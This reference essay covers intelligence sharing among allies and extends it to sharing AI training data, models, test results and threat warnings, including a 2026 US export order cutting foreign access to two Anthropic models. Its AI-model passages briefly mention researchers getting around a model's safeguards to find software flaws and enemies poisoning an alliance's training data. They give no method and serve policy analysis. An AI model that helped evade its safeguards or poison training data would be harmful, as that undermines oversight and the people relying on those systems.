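The five countries share intercepted communications, collection methods and finished assessments, and they divide up coverage of much of the world. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a senior British intelligence official who said that readers in London and Washington seldom know which country produced a piece of signals intelligence. According to guidance in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, a collection of leaked American documents, signals intelligence marked neither NOFORN nor REL TO is automatically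 releasable to the other four. For most other recipients, a disclosure officer has to approve the release of an unmarked report.

Other arrangements are shallower.

| Arrangement | What usually passes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Signals intelligence, collection methods and assessments, much of it routinely | Separate release rules in each American agency |
| NATO | Reports that are often broad, over a shared network | Fear that the least trusted member will leak |
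| United States and South Korea | American signals intelligence in return for reports from South Korean human sources | Different priorities, and suspicion that Washington shares selectively |
| Japan and South Korea | Intelligence on North Korea's military and nuclear activities, under a 2016 agreement | Hostility dating from Japanese colonial rule |

Most sharing is bilateral because every extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. In NATO, some members hesitate to share because Hungary and Turkey have cooperated with Russia. Two allies of the same country may have no agreement to share intelligence with each other. Before 2016, Japan and South Korea could exchange intelligence only by sending it through Washington.

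Even the Five Eyes depend on more than their agreements. Political quarrels have strained the partnership since 2025, but *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (Vucetic and Ben Jaffel, 2026) finds that daily cooperation has continued and stresses the trust that builds among people who work together.

### The risk that a partner cheats

Governments share intelligence because no service can cover everything. Estonia's service has many Russian speakers, and some American allies have embassies in countries where the United States has none. Partners can also specialise, with one photographing a country's missile sites while the other recruits agents in that country's government. This saves both partners money, but leaves each with a serious gap in its intelligence if the other stops cooperating.

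In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh examines how governments deal with the risk that a partner will "defect", or break the agreement. A sender can invent intelligence, hold back something that would change the recipient's policy, or exaggerate the quality of its sources. A recipient can pass the intelligence to another government, deliberately or because it unknowingly employs a spy.

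Cheating of this kind is hard to detect because intelligence services hide their sources even from allies, and a sender can slant its analysis without faking any facts. The threat of a bad reputation, which helps keep governments honest in other fields, is also weaker here because a government that publicly accuses its partner of cheating may have to reveal the secrets they shared.

Walsh argues that states often solve this problem through hierarchy. The stronger state supervises the weaker one's intelligence work and offers money, protection or intelligence in return. In the late 1940s the United States wanted to use the Gehlen Organization, a group of former German army intelligence officers with rare knowledge of Soviet forces. American officials worried that Soviet spies had infiltrated it and that some members' Nazi pasts left them open to blackmail. The CIA therefore paid for much of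 the organisation's work, put staff in each of its departments, received all its reports and insisted on knowing who worked for it. The organisation became independent of American control only after West Germany joined NATO.

The United States supervised Britain much less, because the two countries' interests were closer. It paid for most of the shared collection and stationed many Americans at British sites, which gave it some leverage and direct access to raw signals. The discovery of Soviet spies in the British government did not end the arrangement. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had penetrated their own government about as successfully.

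The German case supports Walsh's theory well. The British case is less clear, because the agreement also committed the United States to sharing most of what it collected, and its text was still secret when Walsh wrote. According to *Book Review* (2010), a review in a CIA journal, Walsh found mixed support in his later book for his hypotheses, one of which was that a state worried about defection will seek a hierarchy.

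### A worked sharing decision

A simple rule can show how a service might weigh these benefits and risks. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. The service shares a report if

v + r > qC

Here v is how much the service's own government gains if the ally acts on the report, and r is the value of the intelligence the service expects in return. The chance of a leak or misuse is q, and C is the harm from losing the source.

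| | Full report, secure ally | Full report, less secure ally | Sanitised report, less secure ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the ally's action, v | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Expected return, r | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of leak or misuse, q | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Cost of losing the source, C | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Total benefit, v + r | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Expected loss, qC | 2.5 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Decision | Share | Withhold | Share |

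Sanitising the report makes it less useful to the ally, which may send less in return. But it also lowers C, the average damage from a leak, because the sanitised version is less likely to expose the engineer if it leaks. The full report passes the test only if q is below 0.10, while the sanitised one passes up to 0.175.

A version can pass the test without being the best choice. At q = 0.05, both versions have a net benefit of 2.5. Between 0.05 and 0.10, the full report still passes, but the sanitised version has a larger net benefit. With these numbers, the service should send the full report only to its most secure partners.

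Delay can also change whether a report passes. At q = 0.08, the full report passes because its benefit of 5 exceeds its expected loss of 4. If officials take so long that v falls from 2 to 0.5, the benefit drops to 3.5 and the report fails.

Nobody can measure q precisely, and a service that has just suffered a leak will probably overestimate it. Allies have to make the same estimate about the United States. Edward Snowden's leak of American documents in 2013 allegedly included material from other Five Eyes members, and in 2017 American media published sensitive British intelligence. Byman notes that cooperation recovered after almost all such cases.

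### Sharing with international bodies

An ally that trusts the sender may act on a tearline, but an international court or inspectorate usually needs more because it has to convince governments that don't trust the sender. This creates what Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call a disclosure dilemma. A state with evidence of another's violation would gain from proving it, but publishing the evidence could teach the violator and other targets how to avoid being watched. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who could then return to the mass graves and remove the evidence.

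States often respond by keeping quiet. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries stop the programme, but still withheld what they knew. Carnegie and Carson explore another possible reason for silence in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. Exposing a violation can weaken the rule that the exposure was meant to defend, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and see it as more threatening.

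Removing the sensitive details works poorly in these cases. A prosecutor can't build an indictment on a conclusion alone, and Carnegie and Carson point out that a government making an accusation nearly always has a stake in the outcome. Without details to check, others may reasonably suspect that the government is manipulating them.

Their solution is for the international body to keep the secrets itself. A few vetted staff receive the evidence, store it securely and check it, and the body publishes only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted such procedures. The United States, which had long resisted handing over classified evidence, then supplied intelligence that helped the tribunal indict top leaders, including Slobodan Milošević.

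Protection can be useful without being perfect. A staff member at one organisation admitted that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but the arrangement was still useful because most states could not. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) also found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing is easier to attribute to better protection than the drop in suspected facilities, because many things affect whether a country builds such a facility.

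Keeping shared intelligence confidential can hide political bias in what states choose to submit. A government with good intelligence can direct inspectors towards its enemies and away from its friends. Other members may be unable to tell, since they can't see the evidence or know what the government left out.

### Why sharing fails between willing allies

Byman studies cases where both governments want to share intelligence but it still arrives late or not at all. He interviewed more than 35 current and former officials and experts, and drew most of his examples from Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland and South Korea. He groups the obstacles into trust, autonomy, security, incompatible systems and bureaucracy.

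Trust and autonomy are problems partly because the United States collects so much more than its allies. According to a 2016 estimate, it supplied 85% of South Korea's signals and imagery intelligence on North Korea. South Korean analysts therefore have little to check American intelligence against if they suspect that Washington selects it to suit its own policy, which is one of the forms of cheating that Walsh describes. South Korea has responded by building its own collection systems, even where they duplicate American ones.

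Incompatible systems also delay sharing. Some American computer systems lack a menu for marking a document as releasable to a particular ally, and some allies have few terminals that can receive shared intelligence. Officials who review documents by hand struggle with the volume of material that AI now helps to process.

Byman is most critical of the American bureaucracy. ODNI tells agencies to keep restrictive markings to a minimum, but each agency makes its own release decisions, and many analysts who handle disclosure have little training and plenty of other work. They can be punished for sharing something they shouldn't have, but get little credit for sharing well. In the terms of the worked example, the country receives v and r, while the analyst personally suffers part of the harm from a leak. So an analyst can sensibly choose NOFORN even when sharing would be better for the country.

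Orders from the top often fail to change this. A foreign intelligence officer told Byman that a four-star general can order the release of everything, but "some guy in tennis shoes" in another office can then notice a missing label and block it. Another official said intelligence his own service had given to the Five Eyes was later labeled NOFORN. The seven-day target is also unreliable. One American official said a decision can take a day or a month, depending largely on how many agencies have to agree.

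These accounts are anonymous, and allied officials have an interest in receiving more intelligence. Byman also asked mainly about problems, although most of the people he interviewed valued the existing sharing. Nobody can measure the harm these failures do, since an ally rarely knows what it didn't receive. But American and foreign officials describe the same incentives, which makes the bureaucratic explanation fairly convincing.

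### Byman's reforms and the security objection

Byman wants to replace NOFORN with "YESFORN" as the default. Agencies would share with trusted allies unless a collector or security officer could show why they should not. He would drop NOFORN from most finished assessments for these allies once editors had removed references to sources. If an agency missed its deadline for a decision, the document would be released automatically, unless it carried additional codewords. He also proposes more and better-trained disclosure officers, less risk of individual punishment, and early experiments on subjects such as climate security, where little of the information is highly classified.

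The security objection is that China and Russia are much better at stealing secrets than the terrorist groups that dominated American intelligence work after 2001. The allies closest to these two countries are often the most useful partners and the most heavily infiltrated. Poland, for example, has found many Russian agents in its security services since the Cold War. A leak can get a source killed or ruin a collection system worth billions of dollars, and later reforms can't undo the damage.

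Small risks also accumulate when sharing becomes routine. If each of ten reports independently has a 5% chance of exposing the same source, the chance that at least one will expose it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Regular sharing may still be worthwhile, since ten reports also bring more benefit than one, but an agency should probably consider the whole series before it starts, especially if it could not replace the source.

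Byman accepts that wider sharing will lead to mistakes, "possibly grievous ones", but argues that withholding intelligence probably does more damage, though that damage is harder to see. Britain took a similar risk early in the Cold War when it shared intelligence with the United States despite doubts about American security, and the relationship became unusually close. The precedent is encouraging, but it is the best-known success, and a single case is weak evidence of how often such risks turn out well.

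His reforms are most convincing where they save time without revealing more about sources. Extra disclosure officers could review the same documents faster, and analysts could write a tearline along with the original report instead of waiting for a request. Automatic release is riskier because an overworked office could release a secret it hadn't reviewed in time. An agency could test the idea by listing the documents it would have released automatically at the deadline, without releasing them, and then checking how many it should have withheld.

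## Sharing AI data, models and warnings among allies

Governments designed their rules for releasing intelligence around reports. Allies that use AI may also want to exchange training data, models, test results and warnings about what AI lets attackers do, and each of these is hard to share for a different reason.

### Training data

Suppose Britain gives the United States 50,000 labelled radar images of warships, and an American contractor uses them to train ship-recognition software. Under originator control, the United States needs British consent to pass the images to Poland. It is much less clear whether the United States needs consent to share the software, whose weights partly reflect the British images. If Britain later withdraws its permission, the Americans can delete the images, but the only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without them. Before training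 starts, the two governments would do better to agree on who may receive the model. The Americans would also have to record which images were used to train each version.

Training AI also requires rawer data than most allies exchange. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how AI could strain alliances, contrasts raw data with finished intelligence, which generally omits technical details. Raw images and intercepts can reveal exactly how good the sender's sensors are, and AI needs them in large quantities. The Five Eyes have an advantage because the 1946 UKUSA agreement committed its members to share "all raw traffic" from signals intelligence without waiting for a request.

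Cryptography may help other allies. With secure multiparty computation, several countries could feed images into a joint system that reports likely targets without showing any country the others' images. But an ally that can't see its partners' images would have trouble noticing if someone had tampered with them. Lin-Greenberg warns that an enemy could "poison" an alliance's data by breaking into the member with the weakest security. In one experiment, researchers used poisoned data to make software mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

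### Models

An ally that receives a model's weights can keep running the model after a dispute, whereas the supplier can cut off access over a network at any time. If the model is commercial, the vendor's licence may cover only the original customer. Export rules can also apply when nothing crosses a border, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export".

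AUKUS, a defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has shown that close allies can exchange models. More than 70 people took part in its first AI trial, in southern England in April 2023. According to the British government's announcement, the three countries' drones and ground vehicles worked together to find and track military targets. The teams exchanged AI models and retrained some while the drones were flying. Later that year, a trial in South Australia tested robotic vehicles under electronic attack. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced plans to use AI on patrol aircraft to process data from each country's sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines.

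The British announcement gave no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how well a model from one country worked on another's drones. The three governments could decide among themselves who received which model. With a commercial frontier model, the developer and its home country's government also have a say.

### Access to frontier models in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations to help them find and fix software flaws. A British minister told the House of Lords that the country's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had received both before release.

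Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Under such an order, a British officer at an allied headquarters that relied on the model would lose access, while an American colleague would still be entitled to use it.

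The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order denied allies a useful tool but left rivals able to find those flaws. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Export experts told Reuters it was doubtful that the export rules applied, because users reach such models remotely.

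Britain reportedly asked for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a claim by a source close to President Trump that there was "zero chance" of one. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence because drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security now use the most capable models.

The restrictions changed several times over the next four months.

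| Date in 2026 | Decision | Effect on allies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | They lose both models but keep Anthropic's older ones |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls | Fable 5 returns the next day, while international partners wait for Mythos 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations | The British institute does not get to test it before release |
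| 10 September | European Commission says the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, has Mythos 5 | The EU gets the older version |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US tests are complete | British tests have to wait |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has dropped the request | The British institute can test unreleased models again |

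Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that the UK AI Security Institute had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who said the White House wanted to review the models first "Because they’re American companies" and added that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. That aim is reasonable when a model can find flaws faster than most experts, since the first country to use it can also make the first repairs. But British testers can find problems that American ones miss, and in June Anthropic cited their work as evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were strong.

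The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British institute did have access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, though perhaps only after American officials had seen them. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credits the October reversal to lobbying by Narayan. Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately responded to questions about the reversal, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

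None of this gives allies lasting access. The Commerce Department wrote in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the department can withdraw access again when it sees fit. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the order might be an early step towards treating AI development as a matter of national security.

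### Test results

An ally can use a test result without having the model, so results should be easier to share than weights. But both countries must measure the same thing. If one air force counts an inflatable decoy as a correctly recognised tank and another as a false alarm, their error rates are not comparable. NATO already has standards for thousands of items and procedures, from aircraft refuelling to satellite imagery. Lin-Greenberg suggests using similar agreements to set common formats, labels and security rules for AI data.

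The dispute in June was partly about how serious it was that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged that developers and governments had no agreed standard for judging such failures in frontier models. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Allied governments could use a shared scale like this, but they should probably check the scores themselves, because some of the companies drafting it would also have their own models scored.

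Sharing results also means admitting flaws. Suppose a government warns an ally that its own drone software often loses track of vehicles at dusk. The warning could save the ally's soldiers, but a spy in the ally's defence ministry could tell the enemy when to move. The vendor may also not want the ally, a potential customer, to hear about the problem.

After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the US government quickly of significant bypasses and let it test the fixes. Anthropic made no equivalent promise to US allies, although it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination. The EU is preparing to do more testing itself. The technology news site Techzine reports that ENISA and the European Commission are working on a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

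### Threat warnings

On 22 June 2026, while the United States was still barring foreigners from Anthropic's two models, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They told business leaders that frontier models would fundamentally change both cyber attack and defence within months. The agencies urged organisations to disconnect systems that need not be online, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten access controls and rehearse their response to a breach. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) issued its own appeal two days later.

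Like a tearline, the joint statement gives no source. It also names no model or incident, so readers can't tell whether the agencies had intercepted an enemy's plans, tested an unreleased model or read published research. This matters little to a company deciding whether to update its software, because the advice is sound anyway. The agencies themselves say the steps "are not new".

An ally deciding whether to take an air-defence network offline would need to know much more, such as which software was at risk and how soon. The Five Eyes may exchange such details privately. They describe their cyber partnership as "deep and transparent", but the public statement doesn't show how much evidence the five governments shared before agreeing on it.

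### A target assessment from an ally

Suppose country A sends its ally, country B, the coordinates of a farm building with the message "probable missile launcher, confidence 87%". A commercial model picked the building out of satellite images, and an analyst in country A approved the result. If B attacks, its own commanders have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

The 87% is a score the model produced, and it may be a poor guide to how often such alerts are right. In an invented example, the software scans 2,000 farm buildings, 10 of which hide launchers. It finds 9 of the 10 but also flags 2% of the others, or about 40. Only 9 of the 49 alerts, or 18%, are correct.

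The accuracy of the assessments B receives depends heavily on how the analyst reviews the alerts. An analyst who compares every alert with other intelligence might keep 8 of the real launchers and reject all but 2 of the false alarms, so that 80% of the assessments reaching B are correct. If the analyst approves everything, the figure stays at 18%. In either case, the analyst could truthfully tell B that a human had reviewed the assessment.

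| What B needs to know | How B would use it | What could prevent its release |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | To check that the images are recent, and that its own earlier reports aren't coming back as apparent confirmation | The images could reveal what A's satellites can see, or a third country may have supplied them |
| Model version | To find out whether A's test results still apply | The vendor may keep it confidential, or A may have recorded only the version of the application built around the model |
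| Error rates | To estimate how many similar alerts are wrong in this kind of terrain | They could expose weaknesses, and the vendor may have no data from classified use |
| Human review | To learn whether the analyst checked other evidence or only looked at the alert | The other evidence may be secret, but A can usually describe the procedure |

Country A could answer some of these questions indirectly. B could send A several hundred images of farm buildings whose contents B knows. A would run them through the current version and return the results, so B would get an error rate for its own region without seeing the model. A would learn something about B's images. A could also keep the version number secret but promise to tell B whenever it changes. If A can answer none of the questions, B can still treat the coordinates as a tip and send a drone to look.

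### Lin-Greenberg's argument and later experience

NATO avoids some of these problems by using one system at a shared headquarters. On 25 March 2025 its communications agency completed the purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. In its announcement, NATO said the system's uses include intelligence, targeting and planning. It also said that the purchase took six months from stating the requirement, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history, and that staff would begin using the system within 30 days. The announcement did not include a price or accuracy figures.

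Lin-Greenberg, writing five years earlier, expected AI to make joint operations harder. Allies with advanced AI would have to do more of the work, as a few air forces did over Kosovo in 1999 because many others had few precision weapons. Allies would struggle to pool data, and enemies could send fake orders through an unfamiliar chain of command. AI would also complicate decisions, because governments would have less time to agree and some would trust the technology more than others. Fake videos could make allies doubt one another's commitments.

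The prediction about trust has held up well. Lin-Greenberg cited a 2018 survey in which 13% of Japanese respondents trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans and 43% of Turks. The survey covered the public, and commanders may think differently. But *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (Kliman, 2026), a paper for the German Marshall Fund think tank, finds a similar division between governments. The United States, Israel and Ukraine use AI for targeting, while America's European allies have generally been more cautious. The United States and its allies still lack a basic common standard for military AI.

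Lin-Greenberg grouped Britain and Germany with the United States as countries well prepared for AI, and Spain and Turkey among those less prepared, but the gap between allies with and without AI has turned out differently. NATO's purchase narrows the gap, since members that could not build such a system can benefit from one at the alliance's headquarters. However, when the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Britain lost access along with everyone else. Its skilled engineers and well-funded testing institute did not help much because it had no frontier model of its own.

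The AUKUS trials suggest that a small group with long experience of sharing can exchange models and work with common data. The trials are weaker evidence that NATO could do the same, because it has many more members and they trust each other less.

Lin-Greenberg's concern about time rests mainly on precedent. In the late 1970s, NATO concluded that the Soviet Union and its allies could prepare an attack in 14 days instead of 30, which left alliance leaders four days to decide on a response instead of a week. In response, NATO gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures and held more exercises. Lin-Greenberg thinks similar delegation could help with AI, but warns that junior commanders might use force in ways their governments did not want. It is hard to know before a crisis whether AI would leave allies too little time to decide.

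### Depending on the same vendors

When allies buy from the same company, they can use the same data formats, train their staff together and receive the same repairs. Byman identified incompatible systems as one obstacle to sharing. In Afghanistan, NATO had to build a common network because the computers of more than three dozen countries generally could not communicate. Buying from the same company from the start could avoid much of this work.

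American and European defence companies are already closely connected. Kliman reports that investors put nearly $9 billion into European defence technology companies in 2025, more than a third of it from the United States. The five leading American start-ups had six contracts with European governments, while their five European counterparts had eight with the US government. Breaking these links would be expensive for both sides.

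But a shared vendor gives its home government power over the other customers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the June shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on one provider. Britain is spending £1.6 billion on its own AI companies and hardware, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee a competitive frontier model.

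Buying from several companies solves only part of the problem. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA already had a cyber security model from OpenAI when Anthropic gave it Mythos 5. A second supplier helps if the first has a technical failure or changes its terms. But OpenAI is also American, so having both suppliers would not protect ENISA from a US government order that covers both.

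A shared vendor can also make allies too confident in each other's conclusions. Suppose B checks the farm building with its own software and gets the same answer as A. If each system wrongly flags 2% of buildings and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same building only once in 2,500 cases. But if B runs the same model on the same image, it will probably repeat A's mistake, and the second check will add almost no evidence.

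For office work and logistics, the convenience of a common vendor probably outweighs these risks, since an armed force can manage for a few weeks without a chatbot. But allies that rely on a foreign model for targeting or air defence need a replacement they can run themselves, even if it is less capable, and a way to check results that doesn't use the same model.

### Proposed remedies

Kliman's most practical suggestion is to divide military AI by use. The United States and Europe could first agree on standards for logistics, cyber defence and the processing of surveillance data, and leave lethal targeting until later. This would let them work together on many systems despite their disagreements. But these uses overlap. The software that found the farm building was processing surveillance data, and its mistake could still lead to a strike. A standard for surveillance software would need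 to require error rates low enough, and records good enough, for targeting.

Kliman also recommends treating sovereignty as separate questions, including who controls data, operations, industry and procurement. A defence ministry might insist on keeping its data at home but accept a foreign company's logistics software. To make such choices, governments need to know how dependent they already are, so Kliman wants them to map investments, contracts, factories and partnerships across the Atlantic.

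Under the other, broader guidelines, governments should start from an ambitious plan for joint military advantage and let each country contribute its strengths, such as American capital, German manufacturing or Ukrainian battlefield experience. They should also include partners in Asia, where Kliman thinks disagreements over sovereignty and military AI are less pronounced.

These proposals mainly concern start-ups and cheap, mass-produced weapons, and do less to help an ally whose supplier's government suddenly withdraws a model. Omran Sharaf, an official in the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry, told Axios that trusted partners should help decide on controls, so that they apply similar standards instead of having restrictions imposed on them. An agreement could go further by promising allies advance notice and the right to keep running the version they have already tested. The United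 States would probably want an exception for emergencies, and the allies would need to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency.

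## How sharing and withholding affect trust and joint work

An ally that relies on American AI models, data or warnings has to judge how long the United States will keep supplying them. Governments have started, limited and stopped intelligence sharing for decades, so its history gives some idea of how allies react. The evidence only partly supports each of three claims that officials and researchers tend to make: that sharing builds trust, that trust must exist before governments will share, and that cutting off intelligence or attaching conditions to it drives allies towards independence.

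### Trust between services and trust between leaders

The Swedish Institute of International Affairs describes trust as being willing to lower your guard despite the risk. In *The Social Ties that Bind*, Tuinier, Brocades Zaalberg and Rietjens (2022) break trust down into judgements about whether a partner is competent, keeps to acceptable standards, and means well. A partner's reputation for competence can matter a great deal. During the Second World War, Germany worked closely on signals intelligence with Finland, whose codebreakers it admired, but much less with Italy, whose codebreakers it held in contempt.

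Trust between intelligence services can differ from trust between political leaders. A European service may think highly of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and still worry about what the White House will do with a report. Intelligence officers often work with the same foreign colleagues for years, while leaders change with elections. But leaders can suspend intelligence sharing however well the officers get along.

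The Conversation's *Where is transatlantic intelligence‑sharing headed under the Trump administration?* (1 April 2026) points out that intelligence services often formed these partnerships themselves, without a formal decision by their governments. It argues that the services have considerable autonomy in dealing with foreign services, though politicians occasionally interfere. Frigo, who interviewed security practitioners about sharing between Britain and the EU after Brexit, found that trust between individuals and organisations made the relationship flexible, but that its long-term stability still depended on agreements between the governments.

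### Seven cases

| Case | What changed | How long it lasted | What followed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, from 1985 | The United States cut back intelligence after New Zealand refused a visit by a warship that might have carried nuclear weapons | More than 20 years, easing gradually | New Zealand kept its nuclear ban and stayed in the Five Eyes | Public decisions |
| Snowden leak, 2013 | Germany later paused some internet surveillance for the NSA | Some months, in 2015 | The work resumed under stricter rules | Official inquiries |
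| Warnings of Russia's invasion, 2021–22 | The United States and Britain shared and published much more than usual | About four months before the invasion | Many European services doubted the warnings until Russia attacked | Public statements and later interviews |
| First US suspension to Ukraine, March 2025 | The United States withheld satellite images and other wartime data | About a week | Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal, and European governments looked for ways to depend less on Washington | Public decisions |
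| Suspected drug boats, 2025 | Britain, and possibly Canada and Colombia, limited what they shared | No known end | Other sharing continued | Press reports |
| Dutch services, October 2025 | They voiced doubts about sharing with Washington and reportedly shared less | No known end | No visible break with Washington | Officials' remarks |
| Second US pause to Ukraine, October 2026 | Ukraine said it had stopped receiving some key intelligence | Three days, according to Ukraine | The United States resumed sharing, and Ukraine hoped for talks | Ukrainian officials, whom President Trump contradicted |

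### Sharing as a source of trust

The warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine are a good test of whether sharing builds trust. By autumn 2021, the United States and Britain had detailed intelligence on Russia's plans, and President Biden decided to act on it. BBC's *Ukraine*, an account of the spies' attempts to stop the war, reports that CIA director William Burns flew to Moscow in early November to warn that Washington knew about the plans. American officials also briefed allies and published some of the intelligence, including claims that Russia might stage an incident as a pretext for war.

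Many European services did not believe Russia would invade Ukraine. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, treats this as one of the major intelligence failures of the period. Faulty American intelligence before the Iraq war was part of the reason. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson quoted in RUSI's *Intelligence sharing by the US and its allies has saved lives* (2025), recalled that it had left some allies sceptical. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, written shortly before the invasion, also mentions worries that publication would expose sources and that repeated warnings would sound like false alarms.

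Months of briefings persuaded only some of these services, which suggests that sharing alone is not enough to build trust. The invasion was much more persuasive because it showed that the Americans and British had been right about Russia's plan, though they had wrongly assumed that Russia would quickly take over the country. Allies then had good reason to take American and British warnings more seriously, but less reason to accept their forecasts of how a war would go.

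Allies could also compare the warnings with their own information. Lungescu said American intelligence, combined with information from partners, enabled NATO to raise the alarm. This suggests sharing builds trust most reliably when the recipient can check the intelligence against its own sources or later events.

The same process can destroy trust when intelligence turns out to be false. Between 2000 and 2002, fabricated claims about Iraqi biological weapons passed from a single source through German services to American decision-makers, who accepted them uncritically. Tuinier and colleagues use the case to show that even a reliable partner can unintentionally pass on bad intelligence. The damage lasted, with allies still citing Iraq almost two decades later.

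Allies cannot check some warnings, even afterwards. In 2024 the CIA told Germany that Russia planned to assassinate Armin Papperger, the head of the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. Germany gave him a security detail as large as the chancellor's, and its services searched for more information. A year later, officials told Stars and Stripes (2025), almost everything Germany knew about the threat still came from the CIA. The protection may have saved Papperger's life, but if it deterred an attack, it also prevented the event that would have confirmed the warning.

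One-sided sharing can strain relations too. American security officials met advisers to Friedrich Merz, now Germany's chancellor, and listed threats that Germany had failed to detect on its own. A German adviser at the meeting said the Americans were unhappy that Germany would be "blind" without them. Under the sharing rule described earlier, the Americans were getting too little in return.

Regular contact may build more trust than the intelligence exchanged. *The social ties that bind* (Tuinier, 2025), a doctoral thesis on intelligence cooperation in the EU, is based on interviews with 47 senior intelligence professionals. Tuinier concludes that interaction encourages cooperation more than exchanging favours does, and that personal relationships reduce rivalry. For example, the heads of European domestic security services had met regularly in the Club de Berne, which gave them a foundation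 for later work against terrorism.

These interviews are with insiders, who may overestimate the importance of their own friendships. Still, the interviews help explain why a service might keep sending routine reports that bring it little immediate benefit. The reports give officers a reason to keep talking, and the contact may be useful in the next crisis.

### Sharing without much trust

Trust makes sharing easier. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment commentary attributed the lack of deep intelligence cooperation in NATO to distrust among members. The Cipher Brief's *Trump and Europe’s intelligence sharing problem* argues that exchanging classified material requires deep trust, which comes from shared circumstances, similar professional cultures and personal relationships. Braat's *Loyalty and Secret Intelligence*, a study of British and Dutch services during the Second World War, found that loyalty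 often affected cooperation more than formal procedures did.

But governments also share intelligence with partners they distrust if they can supervise those partners, as the CIA did with the Gehlen Organization. In *Intelligence Sharing*, an Oxford Research Group interview, Walsh concludes from such cases that trust is only one of the mechanisms that make sharing possible.

Control is an imperfect substitute for trust. Tuinier and colleagues point out that a service must spend money and staff to monitor its partner, and that even if it funds the partner generously, the partner may still refuse its requests. The Dutch domestic security service accepted considerable funding from the CIA in the early Cold War but sometimes flatly refused American requests. Control also doesn't help the weaker partner, which usually cannot supervise the stronger one.

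The Snowden disclosures show how a government can react when it discovers that a friendly service has deceived it. In 2013 they revealed that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had broken into the network of Belgacom, a Belgian telecommunications company. Belgium's oversight committee said it was no longer clear which foreign services were friendly. The country's military intelligence service replied that isolation would be the wrong response and that cooperation had to continue.

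A related scandal revealed that Germany's foreign intelligence service had helped the NSA monitor European officials. Germany then stopped some of the internet surveillance it carried out at the NSA's request. When the work resumed, both sides accepted clearer limits, more formal requests and tighter auditing, according to Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence*. The new rules let Germany better check what it was helping with, so it could resume the work without first regaining its earlier confidence in the NSA.

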